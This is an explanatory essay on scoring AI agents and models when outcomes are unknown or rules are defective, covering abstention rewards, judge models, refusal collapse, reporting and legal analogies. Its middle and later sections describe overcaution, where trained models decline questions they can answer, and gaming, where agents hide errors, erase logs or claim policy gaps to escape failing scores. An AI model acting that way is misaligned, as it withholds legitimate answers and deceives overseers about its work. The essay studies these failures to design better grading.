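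At the end of each training stage, a model proposes clearer wording for the rubric based on the answers collected so far. The system accepts a proposal only if it brings the grader closer to a panel of reference judges on separate answers and a review finds that the original requirement is unchanged. These checks prevent the rubric from drifting toward whatever the model already does. They also mean the method can clarify the refund policy but can't be used to decide whether to refund gifts. Training changed 45.2 percent of the criteria for HealthBench and 29.8 percent for PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

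The full method raised Qwen3-4B's score on the hardest HealthBench questions from 8.83 to 13.02, compared with 10.56 for ordinary training with a fixed rubric. The method also includes other changes, such as adjusting the weights of criteria and checking that an answer contains the evidence for each one. When Fan and Yoon retrained the original model with only the final rubric, it scored 9.04, lower than with ordinary training. They suggest that the revisions help because they follow the model's errors as it learns. They ran each setup only once, so this is tentative, but a rubric repaired for one stage of training may not suit another.

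### Rewarding a report of the defect

Of the five responses, only a reward for reporting teaches the model to bring a defect to someone's attention. The closest experiment concerns questions with missing information. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that models often noticed in their reasoning that a question lacked a necessary fact but answered anyway. One model noticed in 45.3 percent of such cases and declined to answer in only 18.6 percent. They trained models with this reward:

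| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has enough information | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lacks necessary information | not possible | 0 | +1 |

The −1 is meant to stop the model from declining whenever a question is hard. Let q be the probability that the question is defective, given the information the model has, and let c be the probability that the model would answer correctly if the question is not defective.

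1. Answering earns (1 − q) × c on average.
2. Declining earns q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1.
3. Declining therefore pays more when q is greater than (1 + c) ÷ (2 + c).

A model that cannot answer correctly (c = 0) gains by declining only if the question is more likely defective than not (q above 50 percent). If it would be right 90 percent of the time, it should decline only when q is above about 66 percent. Without the penalty, the threshold would be c ÷ (1 + c), and a model that cannot answer correctly would gain by declining whenever there was any chance of a defect.

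Gu and colleagues compared this reward with a prompt that asked the model to check for missing information, and with their full method, Judge-Then-Solve. That method uses the same reward but also trains the model to state whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking:

| Method | DeepSeek: declined defective questions | DeepSeek: correct on sound ones | Qwen: declined defective questions | Qwen: correct on sound ones |
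|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.6% | 91.8% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt only | 52.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Reward only | 52.7% | 90.3% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The reward alone was no better than the prompt at getting models to decline, but it lowered accuracy on sound questions less. Judge-Then-Solve made the models decline most often, but it lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by about four or five points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common defective questions are and how harmful unsupported answers are. Gu and colleagues trained each model once per method, mostly on math problems, but their tests included medicine and history.

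The reward works only if the developer knows which questions are defective. Gu and colleagues knew because their training problems were labeled as complete or missing a premise, and Zhong and colleagues could produce impossible coding tasks with known defects. When nobody planted the defect, someone has to check the report before scoring it. If the refund agent reports that the policy doesn't mention gifts, the company can check by reading the policy. If the agent overlooked a clause that covers gifts, the report should lose a point. Otherwise, the agent could avoid difficult refunds by reporting gaps that don't exist.

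## Giving raters, reward models and judges a way to abstain

Like an agent, a grader can report that a case has no clear verdict, but only if its form or software accepts an answer other than pass or fail. A grader that gives neither verdict *abstains*. The classical rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on automatic recognition.

Suppose a grader receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right one, and d for abstaining. If it gives the most likely verdict and has a probability e of being wrong, its expected penalty is e, so it should abstain when e is greater than d. With only two possible verdicts, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so abstaining never lowers the expected penalty if d is 0.5 or more.

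The same rule applies to a model that takes a test. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers a test that gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for no answer. If a model has probability q of being right, it scores q − λ(1 − q) points on average by answering, which is more than zero when q is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). If a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, the model should answer only when it is more than about 82 percent sure.

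One kind of mistake is often worse than another. In the example of the unlogged check, suppose the loss is 50 for passing an agent that skipped the check, 10 for failing an agent that ran it, and 2 for recovering the log. Let q be the probability that the agent ran the check.

1. Passing the run costs 50 × (1 − q) on average.
2. Failing it costs 10 × q on average.
3. Abstaining and recovering the log costs 2.

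The grader should pass the run if q is above 96 percent, fail it if q is below 20 percent, and otherwise abstain. If q is 90 percent, meaning that nine in ten agents that leave such a record ran the check, the expected loss is 5 for passing and 9 for failing. Recovering the log has a lower loss than either, so the grader should abstain and recover it. If recovery had a loss of 6 instead, the grader should pass the run without the log.

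The rule doesn't work for the unforeseen customer, because no verdict is right until the company decides about gifts. The grader has the whole log and is almost certain to be right about what the agent did, so under the rule it should never abstain. A developer could let q stand for the probability that the company will eventually allow gift refunds, and the formula would then produce an answer. But that answer would be a forecast of the company's decision, which no further evidence about the run could improve.

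Confidence also doesn't help graders detect when a specification gives a clear but unintended verdict. A program that compares a refund of 4,000 yen with a cap of 100 will always find the refund too large, even if the cap was meant in dollars. Graders therefore need two ways to abstain, one for missing facts and one for a specification that doesn't settle the case.

### Forced choices and response sets

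Most rating forms use *forced choice*, where the rater must pick exactly one option. With a *response set*, the rater marks every option that is reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task underspecified if it has more possible response sets than options, because a forced choice then loses information. Adding a "Maybe" option would fix this for a yes-or-no question if raters always used it when both answers were reasonable.

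The lost information matters when developers check a judge model against human raters. Suppose 100 people rate whether the refund agent explained the resolution clearly, and a judge model rates the same reply 100 times. Both find the same answers reasonable equally often, but they differ in which answer they pick when they would accept either:

| | Only yes | Only no | Both | Says yes if forced to choose |
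|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (pick yes in 80% of "both" cases) | 40 | 20 | 40 | 72 |
| Judge model (picks yes in 20% of "both" cases) | 40 | 20 | 40 | 48 |

If the majority decides, the people pass the reply and the judge fails it, even though they agree completely about which answers are reasonable. Conversely, a judge that rates only yes as reasonable 72 times and only no as reasonable 28 times would match the people's forced choices exactly, but would never rate both answers as reasonable, even though both are defensible.

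Guerdan and colleagues break down forced choices into which options raters would find reasonable if they were careful, the errors they make through inattention, and how they choose between reasonable options. Forced choices alone don't show how much each contributes, so a developer needs at least a sample of response sets.

A later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected with response sets. The typical loss was smaller, but the usual check against forced-choice ratings would not reveal even a loss that large.

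A response set that contains both answers still doesn't show why both are reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. More context might settle an ambiguous case, but a vague concept needs a better definition. To know which to provide, a developer would need raters to give a reason with their answer.

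Some rating forms combine different reasons for abstaining in one label. For Meta's Llama 2 (2023), raters picked the better of two answers and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Raters could choose the last label either because they found the answers nearly equal or because they couldn't tell which was better. Suppose two replies to a customer are identical except that one describes the refund as complete and the other as pending. A rater who can't see the payment system would have to choose "unsure", even though one reply is false and could be much worse than the other.

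### Ties and doubt in reward models

A reward model trained on such comparisons usually has no way to abstain, and it gives every answer a score. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer answer A to answer B:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a share s of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the best-fitting reward gap between them is log(s ÷ (1 − s)). The gap is 2.20 if 90 percent prefer A, 0.41 if 60 percent do, and zero if raters are evenly split. An even split can mean that the answers are equally good, that half of the raters strongly prefer each answer, or that nobody has the facts to decide, and the reward model learns the same gap in all three cases.

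Llama 2's developers trained its reward models to leave a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the rater had marked a clearer preference, and set no minimum gap for pairs marked "negligibly better / unsure". Those pairs still affected the reward model, because training pushed the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's. If unsure raters choose at random, these effects cancel out over many pairs. But if they tend to choose the longer answer, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Llama 2's safety reward model agreed with raters on about 94 percent of the "significantly better" pairs but only about 55 percent of the "negligibly better / unsure" ones, which is not much better than guessing.

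Developers often lose more information when they keep only the majority's choice before training, because a 3–2 vote then looks the same as a 5–0 vote. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models failed to distinguish pairs of answers that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. They proposed reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range can show that people disagree, but not whether they have different tastes, lack a fact or read the instructions differently.

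A reward model can also give ties their own probability. Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model does this by counting an answer as the winner only if it is ahead by some margin. If the margin is 1 and the scores are equal, each answer wins 27 percent of the time and 46 percent of comparisons are ties. If A's score is 2 higher, A wins 73 percent of the time, B wins 5 percent and 22 percent are ties. This works well if raters use "tie" only for answers of equal quality. If they also use it when they can't tell which answer is better, the reward model learns that the two refund replies are equally good, although one of them is false.

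Response sets would improve the data rather than the formula, because they let a rater who finds either answer defensible record that directly. So far, Guerdan and colleagues have tested response sets for selecting judges, but not for training reward models.

### "Unknown" as a judge's answer

A developer can give a model judge the option to abstain by adding a single line to its instructions. Anthropic advises telling the judge to return "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information, so that it doesn't make up a verdict. Anthropic also suggests grading each dimension of a task with a separate judge, which lets a developer keep the clear verdicts.

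Suppose three judges each grade the refund agent's reply on one criterion. The first finds it empathetic, the second finds it clear, and the third returns "Unknown" on whether it followed company policy, because the policy lookup is missing from the log. With equal weights, the reply scores 67 percent if "Unknown" counts as a failure and 100 percent if the developer drops that criterion. Dropping it assumes that the agent would have done as well on the missing criterion as on the other two. Recording the score as 67 to 100 percent avoids that assumption.

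The option to abstain helps only if judges use it, and several models in *TelemetrySuffBench* named a cause even when a detailed log could not establish one. An "Unknown" option defined as too little information doesn't cover the gift refund, where the judge has all the information it needs about the run. For such cases, the judge needs another option, such as "the policy does not settle this", and should have to name the missing or conflicting rule so that someone can check the claim.

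### How strict a judge should be

A judge that can't abstain has to pass or fail even the answers it is unsure about. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied how this affects a model learning when to say "I don't know". In 814 training runs, they taught two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or decline. An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

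Without seeing a reference answer, most of the judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted it if the estimate was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Answering then earned more than 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 for declining, so the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 50 or 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. The table shows the results for Llama after training on questions about well-known people, places and things. Scores are out of 100, and declining every question would earn 50.

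| Grader in training | Score on new questions | Capitals of former states that it knew but declined to give |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Judge with a threshold of 0.5 | 81.7 | 0% |
| Judge that accepts 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Judge that accepts 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |
| Model's own majority answer | 82.9 | 11% |

The last column covers 187 capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Llama had named all of these capitals correctly before training, and none of them appeared in training. Training with the strictest judge led Llama to decline almost all of them, though it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama still gave the right capital for 94 percent of the questions it had declined.

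Only a few training questions caused this. Llama correctly answered 12 questions about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of the answers. For example, it gave "Rome" for the Roman Republic a 96 percent chance of being right, but at that strictness it accepted only answers above 98 percent. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on these 12 answers. When they accepted all 12, Llama declined 31 percent of the questions about former capitals that it could answer correctly. Rejecting four raised the share to 85 percent, and rejecting all 12 raised it to 97 percent.

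Ordinary monitoring would have missed the problem, because models trained with strict judges declined about as many questions that they could answer as models trained with equally strict random rejections. The strict judges' models, however, concentrated their refusals in particular categories. Adding more judges didn't help, because the judges were uncertain in the same cases. When a majority vote of five judges was set to the same strictness, the two models declined 85 and 95 percent of the questions about former capitals that they could answer.

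A judge that could abstain might do less harm, because it would not have to fail an answer like "Rome" that has a 96 percent chance of being right. If the developer gave answers on which the judge abstained the same 0.5 reward as "I don't know", the model would have no reason to prefer declining in those cases. Yue and Vance did not test this. Instead, they removed the judge and sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the answer key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

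Training on the model's own majority answers came within 0.2 points of training on the answer key, averaged over both models and three question sets. It did worse for Qwen on one set, where the model was often confidently wrong, so developers need some labeled answers to choose a cutoff. The experiments cover only short factual questions and small models. When Yue and Vance tried a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections were not concentrated in categories, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs there too.

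### When the model itself declines

A judge answers "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence to grade a run, and the developer decides how to score that run. A model's "I don't know" is part of the run itself, so the grader can pass or fail it like any other answer. The judge may be certain that the model was right to decline, or may answer "Unknown" because it can't tell.

Rewards meant to teach a model to decline when it is unsure can instead teach it to decline everything. Che and colleagues explain how this happens when a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ and declining scores 0. Suppose λ is 4.5, and the model would answer half its questions with 90 percent accuracy and the other half with 20 percent accuracy. Answering earns 0.45 on average for the easier questions and −3.4 for the harder ones. The best policy is to answer only the easier ones. But if the same internal setting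 controls how readily the model answers both kinds, the loss on the harder questions outweighs the gain on the easier ones, and training makes the model less willing to answer either. This looks like progress because the average score rises from about −1.5 toward zero.

The KL penalty that developers usually add doesn't prevent the collapse. Let a be the probability that the model answers, v the log odds of answering, log(a ÷ (1 − a)), v₀ the starting value of v, and β the strength of the penalty.

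1. If answering earns m on average, the expected score is a × m.
2. A small change in v changes a by a(1 − a) times as much, so the reward pushes v with a force of a(1 − a) × m.
3. The KL penalty pulls v back with a force of β × a(1 − a) × (v − v₀).

Both forces contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 if the model answers half the time and about 0.001 if it answers once in a thousand. Once a model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty does much to make it start again. The collapse also requires that answering everything loses points on average and that the questions share a limited internal signal. If training could adjust each question separately, the model would learn to answer the easier ones.

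Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control where the harder questions no longer affected the reward, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

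GRPO can also undo the intended penalty. When the model rarely answers, a group of eight runs will usually contain at most one answer. If that answer is wrong and scores −4.5 while the seven refusals score 0, its advantage is −2.65 after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A wrong answer that scored −1 would have the same advantage, and a right answer would have +2.65. Training then favors answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, although the −4.5 penalty was meant to raise that threshold to 82 percent.

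Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from a scheme where λ is 1, so a model should answer whenever it has more than an even chance of being right. Their method adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each refusal, where p is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right. Refusals therefore gain 0.5 when a quarter of the attempts are right and lose 0.5 when three quarters are. The correction strengthens the signal on clearly easy or hard questions but keeps the threshold for answering at 50 percent. They add it after computing the advantages because changing the reward itself would alter the group's average and weaken the signal for right answers. TIAR did better than the fixed rewards on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost the same accuracy, but the gain is uncertain because they trained each model only once.

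Che and colleagues instead train the model without an option to refuse. It answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns a reward for being right plus 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the developer hides answers whose confidence is below the chosen threshold.

Used alone, the confidence score can reward a model for being less accurate. A model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports that confidence earns 0.79 on average, but it would earn 0.91 if it were right only 10 percent of the time, because its failures would be easier to predict. To outweigh this effect, the reward for being right needs a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, the small model went from answering 47 percent of questions to around 80 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. Che and colleagues read the confidence from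 inside the model, so they haven't shown that the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

Wrong training examples can also produce blanket refusal. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained a model to refuse to act on analyses whose evidence didn't support their conclusions. It did so in all 40 tests, up from 25 percent before training, and an automatic judge scored it as wrongly refusing only 1.1 percent of 281 sound claims. A model given the same training, but with the claims and answers mismatched, wrongly refused 91.1 percent of the sound claims. The automatic judge still marked 56.2 percent of that model's answers to the unsound claims as correct, while other model raters accepted only 5 percent. The study was small and had no human raters, but it shows why developers should count refusals of sound claims as well as unsound ones.

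### Reporting runs without a verdict

A single success rate can hide how many runs had no verdict. Suppose an evaluation of 100 runs has 70 passes, 15 failures, 10 unknown outcomes and 5 runs on tasks whose specification turned out to be defective. At least four success rates are possible:

| Calculation | Success rate | How it treats the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 70 ÷ 100 | 70.0% | Counts unknown and defective runs as failures |
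| 70 ÷ 85 | 82.4% | Leaves both out |
| 70 ÷ 95 | 73.7% | Leaves out defective runs and counts unknown ones as failures |
| 80 ÷ 95 | 84.2% | Leaves out defective runs and counts unknown ones as passes |

The 70 percent figure counts faults in the tasks against the agent. The 82.4 percent figure doesn't, but it describes all 95 sound runs only if the unknown ones would have passed as often as the others. The last two rows don't depend on that assumption. Whatever happened in the 10 unknown runs, the agent passed between 73.7 and 84.2 percent of the runs on sound tasks. The five defective runs don't widen this range, because they have no correct verdict. The report should still include their number, since readers may disagree about which tasks were defective.

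The range can change a comparison. Suppose a second agent has 75 passes, 20 failures and no unknown outcomes on the same tasks, for a success rate of 78.9 percent. That is lower than the first agent's 82.4 percent but inside the first agent's range, so the results don't show which agent did better. Recovering some logs could narrow the range. If four of the first agent's unknown runs turned out to be three passes and one failure, its range would be 76.8 to 83.2 percent. The range also doesn't include chance variation, which would remain even if every outcome were known.

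Medical researchers face a similar choice when a diagnostic test gives no clear result. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes invalid results, where something went wrong with the test, from valid but inconclusive ones, where the test worked but gave an intermediate reading. It recommends reporting both, because leaving them out can make a test look more accurate than it is in practice. If a test is positive for 80 of 100 sick patients, negative for 10 and inconclusive for 10, its detection rate is 80 percent when all the patients are counted and 89 percent when the inconclusive results are left out.

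A spoiled blood sample is like a crashed grader, and an intermediate test result is like a log that fits both a pass and a failure. In both medical cases, the patient either has the disease or doesn't, so a better test could show which. The medical categories don't cover a gift refund under a policy that doesn't mention gifts, because that case has no underlying answer to find.

*ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar distinction to agents that repair and complete scientific software. It excludes runs from the total if the grader crashed, produced a malformed score or had no reference to compare with. It counts a run as a failure if the agent ran out of time, because the test measures what an agent can do within an hour. If 6 of the 10 unknown runs in the earlier example were grader crashes and 4 were timeouts, this rule would give 70 ÷ 89, or 78.7 percent.

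The score then depends partly on the time limit, so a report has to state the limit. With one hour per task, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1 percent of the tasks and the model Astra solved 63.1 percent, but after the first ten minutes, Astra had solved 49.6 percent and Fable only 25.9 percent. In training, Geng and colleagues instead leave the steps of cut-off runs out of the model's updates.

As in training, excluding errors is fair only if the agent didn't cause them. Geng and colleagues exclude errors such as running out of memory, which the agent's own program could have caused, so a report should list exclusions by cause for each agent.

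## The argument for treating them differently, and the objections

Listing unsettled runs by cause takes work. A developer could avoid it by putting every run without a verdict under one heading and giving them all the same score. The argument against doing so has five premises:

1. Unknowable outcomes and broken specifications have different causes.
2. They need different repairs: more evidence for an unknowable outcome, and a better specification for a broken one.
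3. A single label doesn't show which repair a case needs.
4. Graders can tell the two apart well enough.
5. The benefit of separating them exceeds the cost.

If all five are true, graders should have two labels. It doesn't follow that the two labels need different scores.

### Causes and repairs

The causes usually differ in who is responsible for them. An engineer maintains the logging that lost the eligibility check, and a manager wrote the policy that left out gifts. But a missing document can also look like a gap in the rules. Suppose the company decided last year that gifts qualify for refunds, and nobody gave the grader the memo. A complete record of the run still wouldn't settle the refund, so the grader's specification is broken, but someone can fix it by finding the memo, without making a new decision. *北海大陸棚事件と核兵器使用の合法性事件における non liquet*, a Japanese article on two international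 court cases, quotes a legal encyclopedia that makes a similar distinction between cases where no rule exists and cases where the court can't determine what the rule is.

A gap can also be deliberate. *Silence in International Law* (Quane, 2014) describes the legal scholar Lucien Siorat's distinction between gaps that lawmakers left by accident and gaps they left on purpose. A company might leave gifts out of its policy because it wants its staff to use their judgment. In that case the policy isn't broken, a reasonable refund and a reasonable refusal should both pass, and a new rule would take away freedom the company meant to give its staff. The policy's text is the same whether the gap is accidental or deliberate, so someone has to ask the company.

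The company can deal with unlogged checks by improving its logs or by changing the policy so that the agent must copy the result of each check into the customer's ticket. Either change would record the results in later runs. But better logging can't settle how the policy should treat gifts, because no fact about a run can show what the company wants to do about them.

A longer specification isn't always better. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a betting market on whether the US government would forgive student debt. The rules carefully defined what counted as broad relief, but they also required a law or an executive order. The government announced relief by another route, and many traders lost money because they had missed that requirement. The commenter concludes that each added condition is another chance for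 the rules to diverge from the question people care about.

The premise about labels is true mainly when there are too many cases to read. Suppose a company counts 100 runs without a verdict in March and 100 in April. In March, 90 of them had lost logs, and in April, 90 involved gifts. The total is the same, but the company needed an engineer in March and a policy decision in April. In a small evaluation, a written note on each run would show this difference as well as a second label would. Training may involve millions of runs, so developers need categories that software can count.

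### When graders misfile cases

An obvious objection is that graders will put cases in the wrong category. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately graders separate these two problems. In the Terminal-Bench study, AI judges matched labels assigned by hand on about three-quarters of the disputed runs, though they were sorting runs into different categories. Suppose, then, that graders are right 80 percent of the time about 100 unsettled runs, of which 60 are unknown outcomes and 40 have defective specifications:

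| | Sent for repair of the specification | Sent for an evidence search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective specification | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Unknown outcome | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Of the 44 runs sent for repair, 32 (73 percent) belong there, compared with 40 percent of all 100 runs. That share falls if defects are rare. If only 5 of the 100 runs had a defective specification, the same graders would send 23 for repair, and only 4 would belong there.

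Whether this sorting saves time depends on how long each kind of review takes. Let *e* be the time for an evidence search and *r* the time for a policy review. Suppose that a reviewer doing either one will find out if the case belongs in the other pile.

1. Without sorting, reviewers can search for evidence in all 100 cases and then review the policy in the 40 where the facts turn out to be complete. This takes 100*e* + 40*r*.
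2. With sorting, they search for evidence in the 60 unknown cases and the 8 misfiled defects, and review the policy for the 40 defects and the 12 misfiled unknown cases. This takes 68*e* + 52*r*.
3. Sorting therefore saves 32*e* − 12*r*, before counting the time that the sorting takes.

If both reviews take 30 minutes, sorting saves 10 hours out of 70. If an evidence search takes only 10 minutes, sorting wastes 40 minutes, and reviewers would do better to search for evidence in every case first. Counting only staff time, the premise that sorting saves more time than it takes is sometimes false.

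The larger benefit comes from cases that recur. Once the company decides about gifts, graders can settle every later gift refund, so the company needs to find each defect only once. Suppose the 40 defective runs come from five faulty rules, eight runs per rule. If the graders' mistakes were independent, the chance of misfiling all eight runs from a given rule would be about three in a million. But graders tend to repeat their mistakes on similar cases, as the judges did with the capitals of former states, so the risk is much higher. A person could reduce it by checking a random sample of the runs that graders sent for an evidence search.

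The worst misfiling would lead someone to rewrite a sound rule. A manager who sees dozens of unlogged checks in the repair pile might conclude that graders can't apply the eligibility rule, and delete it. Before changing a rule, the manager should have to describe a fully recorded run that the rule fails to settle. The manager could easily do this for a gift refund, but could not describe one for the eligibility rule, because a full record would show whether the agent ran the check.

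### Different labels and the same score

Even if graders sort perfectly, the two labels can lead to the same score. Metaculus labels unclear events and unclear questions differently but scores neither. For a model in training, a better guide to the score is whether the model's own behavior brought the problem about. The table gives an example and a defensible score for each combination:

| | The agent did not bring it about | The agent brought it about |
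|---|---|---|
| **Unknown outcome** | A logging fault erased the eligibility check. Recover the log, or leave the run out of both the update and the group's average. | The agent discarded the error messages. Score the run as a failure. |
| **Broken specification** | A customer returned a gift. Leave out the whole group of runs until the company decides. | The agent upgraded a ticket to get around a ban on changes. Score the run as a failure if the agent could have asked first. |

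The scores depend more on the column than on the row because of what the agent can gain. As with hidden failures, an agent gains by turning a failed run into an unsettled one unless unsettled runs also score as failures. This is true whether a missing fact or a faulty rule leaves the run unsettled. If the agent has no influence over which runs go unsettled, the developer can choose the most accurate score. Failing every unsettled run would be simpler, but in the example of the three working styles, it ranked the style with the crashing server below a worse one.

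Which row a case falls in still matters for accuracy. Graders can use a sample of recovered logs to work out what mark the erased runs deserve, but they can't work out the right mark for gift refunds by sampling them. The row also affects how much to leave out, since a logging fault may hit only one run in a group.

The score for the ticket upgrade is the hardest to defend. A failing score is usually correct for an agent that hides its errors, because most of those runs did fail. But an agent that upgrades the ticket fails because of a disputed clause, even though it obeyed the policy on one plausible reading. Leaving the run out would avoid choosing between readings, but agents could then escape a failing score by upgrading the ticket. The failing score is easier to accept when the agent can ask a supervisor, because an agent that asks can pass under any reading of the policy. It then doesn't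 have to learn to refuse whenever a rule is unclear. If the task gives the agent nobody to ask, the developer should fix the task before using it again.

The grader can rarely tell from one run whether the agent caused the problem, but comparing many runs can help. If logs go missing in 3 percent of all refunds and in 12 percent of those where the agent used a certain command, the command is the likely cause, unless the agent mostly uses it on tasks that lose logs anyway. The developer can check by running the same tasks with and without the command.

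### A category worth aiming for

Any category that escapes a penalty gives an agent a reason to make its failures look like they belong in it, even if developers created the category for honest reasons. If graders leave out runs with defective specifications, for example, an agent could end a botched refund with a note that the policy was unclear. An agent that fails 20 of 100 refunds and gets half of those failures left out raises its success rate from 80 percent to 89 percent (80 out of 90). The scheme in the table has the same weakness, because the agent would gain by making a problem look like someone else's fault.

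Part of the answer is that the agent's own account should not decide the category. An agent's note that a policy is unclear can prompt a review, but the run should be exempt only after someone finds the gap in the policy itself. When evidence is missing, the developer can go further and count doubt against whoever controls the evidence. For example, the run fails if the agent could have saved the result of its eligibility check and didn't.

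The same principle gives a different answer for broken specifications. The developer or the company controls the rules, so doubt about a rule should count in the agent's favor. It seems unfair to penalize an agent for breaking a rule that nobody wrote. But if every doubtful case passes, training will favor agents that look for doubtful cases. Legal systems have long used separate tools for these two kinds of doubt.

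### Unproven facts in court

When the evidence doesn't show what happened, a court can still reach a verdict because one side has the *burden of proof*. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the education plan that his school district offered. The judge at the first hearing found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The U.S. Supreme Court placed the burden on the side seeking relief, in this case the parents.

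The parents' best argument was that nobody should have to prove facts that mainly the other side knows. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that courts sometimes follow this rule but didn't apply it here, because the law already gave parents access to their child's records and to an independent evaluation. A developer could likewise decide that the agent doesn't need to prove it paid if the grader can read the payment provider's ledger. The Court also noted that a burden of proof on schools might lead them to spend more on preparing evidence, and the law didn't say whether money should go to that or to teaching. A burden of proof on the refund agent could similarly lead it to overjustify its actions.

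*Allocating the Burden of Proof*, Hay's 1997 economic analysis, treats the burden as a default rule under which the side that bears it loses if neither side presents evidence. There is less reason to place the burden on a side that would find it expensive to present evidence, is probably right, or has a lot at stake, or if a wrong decision against that side would do a lot of harm. By these criteria, the refund agent should have to show that it ran the eligibility check, since copying the result into a ticket takes almost no effort. It should not have to prove its motives, because it has no way to do so. If the agent couldn't have saved the result and most agents run the check, ruling against it by default would usually be wrong.

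American law also considers why the evidence is missing. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article on lost electronic evidence in federal courts, explains a rule that took effect that December. The rule applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and nobody can restore or replace it. What a court may do then depends on the reason for the loss:

| Why the evidence is gone | What the court may do |
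|---|---|
| The party meant to deprive the other side of it | Presume that it was unfavorable to that party, or decide the whole case against it |
| The party was careless, and the loss harms the other side | Take measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm |
| An event outside the party's control, such as a flood, destroyed it | Possibly nothing |

The first row corresponds to the discarded error messages and the last to the logging fault. Before the rule, several federal appeals courts allowed the unfavorable presumption for negligence alone. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017) quotes the chair of the subcommittee that drafted the rule, who hoped it would encourage reasonable care, cure any harm and deter deliberate failures to preserve evidence.

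Because this rule applies only when evidence is lost, it provides no penalty if a party deliberately deletes electronic files but the other side gets copies elsewhere, although courts may have other powers to punish the attempt. A developer who grades only the refund would leave the same gap. An agent that tried to erase its log would lose nothing if a backup survived and would benefit if none did. The specification therefore needs a separate rule against tampering with evidence that applies even when the attempt fails.

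### Gaps in the law

The burden of proof can't settle a case when the facts are clear but the law has no answer. A court's declaration of such a gap is called a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". In the Roman Republic the phrase was a verdict for cases where guilt or innocence was unclear, so it originally covered missing facts. International lawyers now use it mainly for gaps in the law.

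The best-known modern example, which mixes the two, is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court found that this would generally break the rules of armed conflict, but that it could not decide about extreme self-defense, with a state's survival at stake, because of both the state of the law and the available facts. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* (Higgins, 1996) called this a non liquet because the Court did not blame only inadequate facts and argument about "clean" and "precise" weapons.

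Higgins also doubted that the law had a gap. Self-defense is one of the best-developed areas of international law, and in her view the Court had never systematically applied the law to nuclear weapons. A grader that reports a gap in a refund policy may also have skipped applying the policy, which is another reason to make the grader name the missing rule. Higgins pointed out that by declining to answer, the Court left open the possibility that a use of nuclear weapons could break humanitarian law and still be lawful, a position even the nuclear powers had not argued for.

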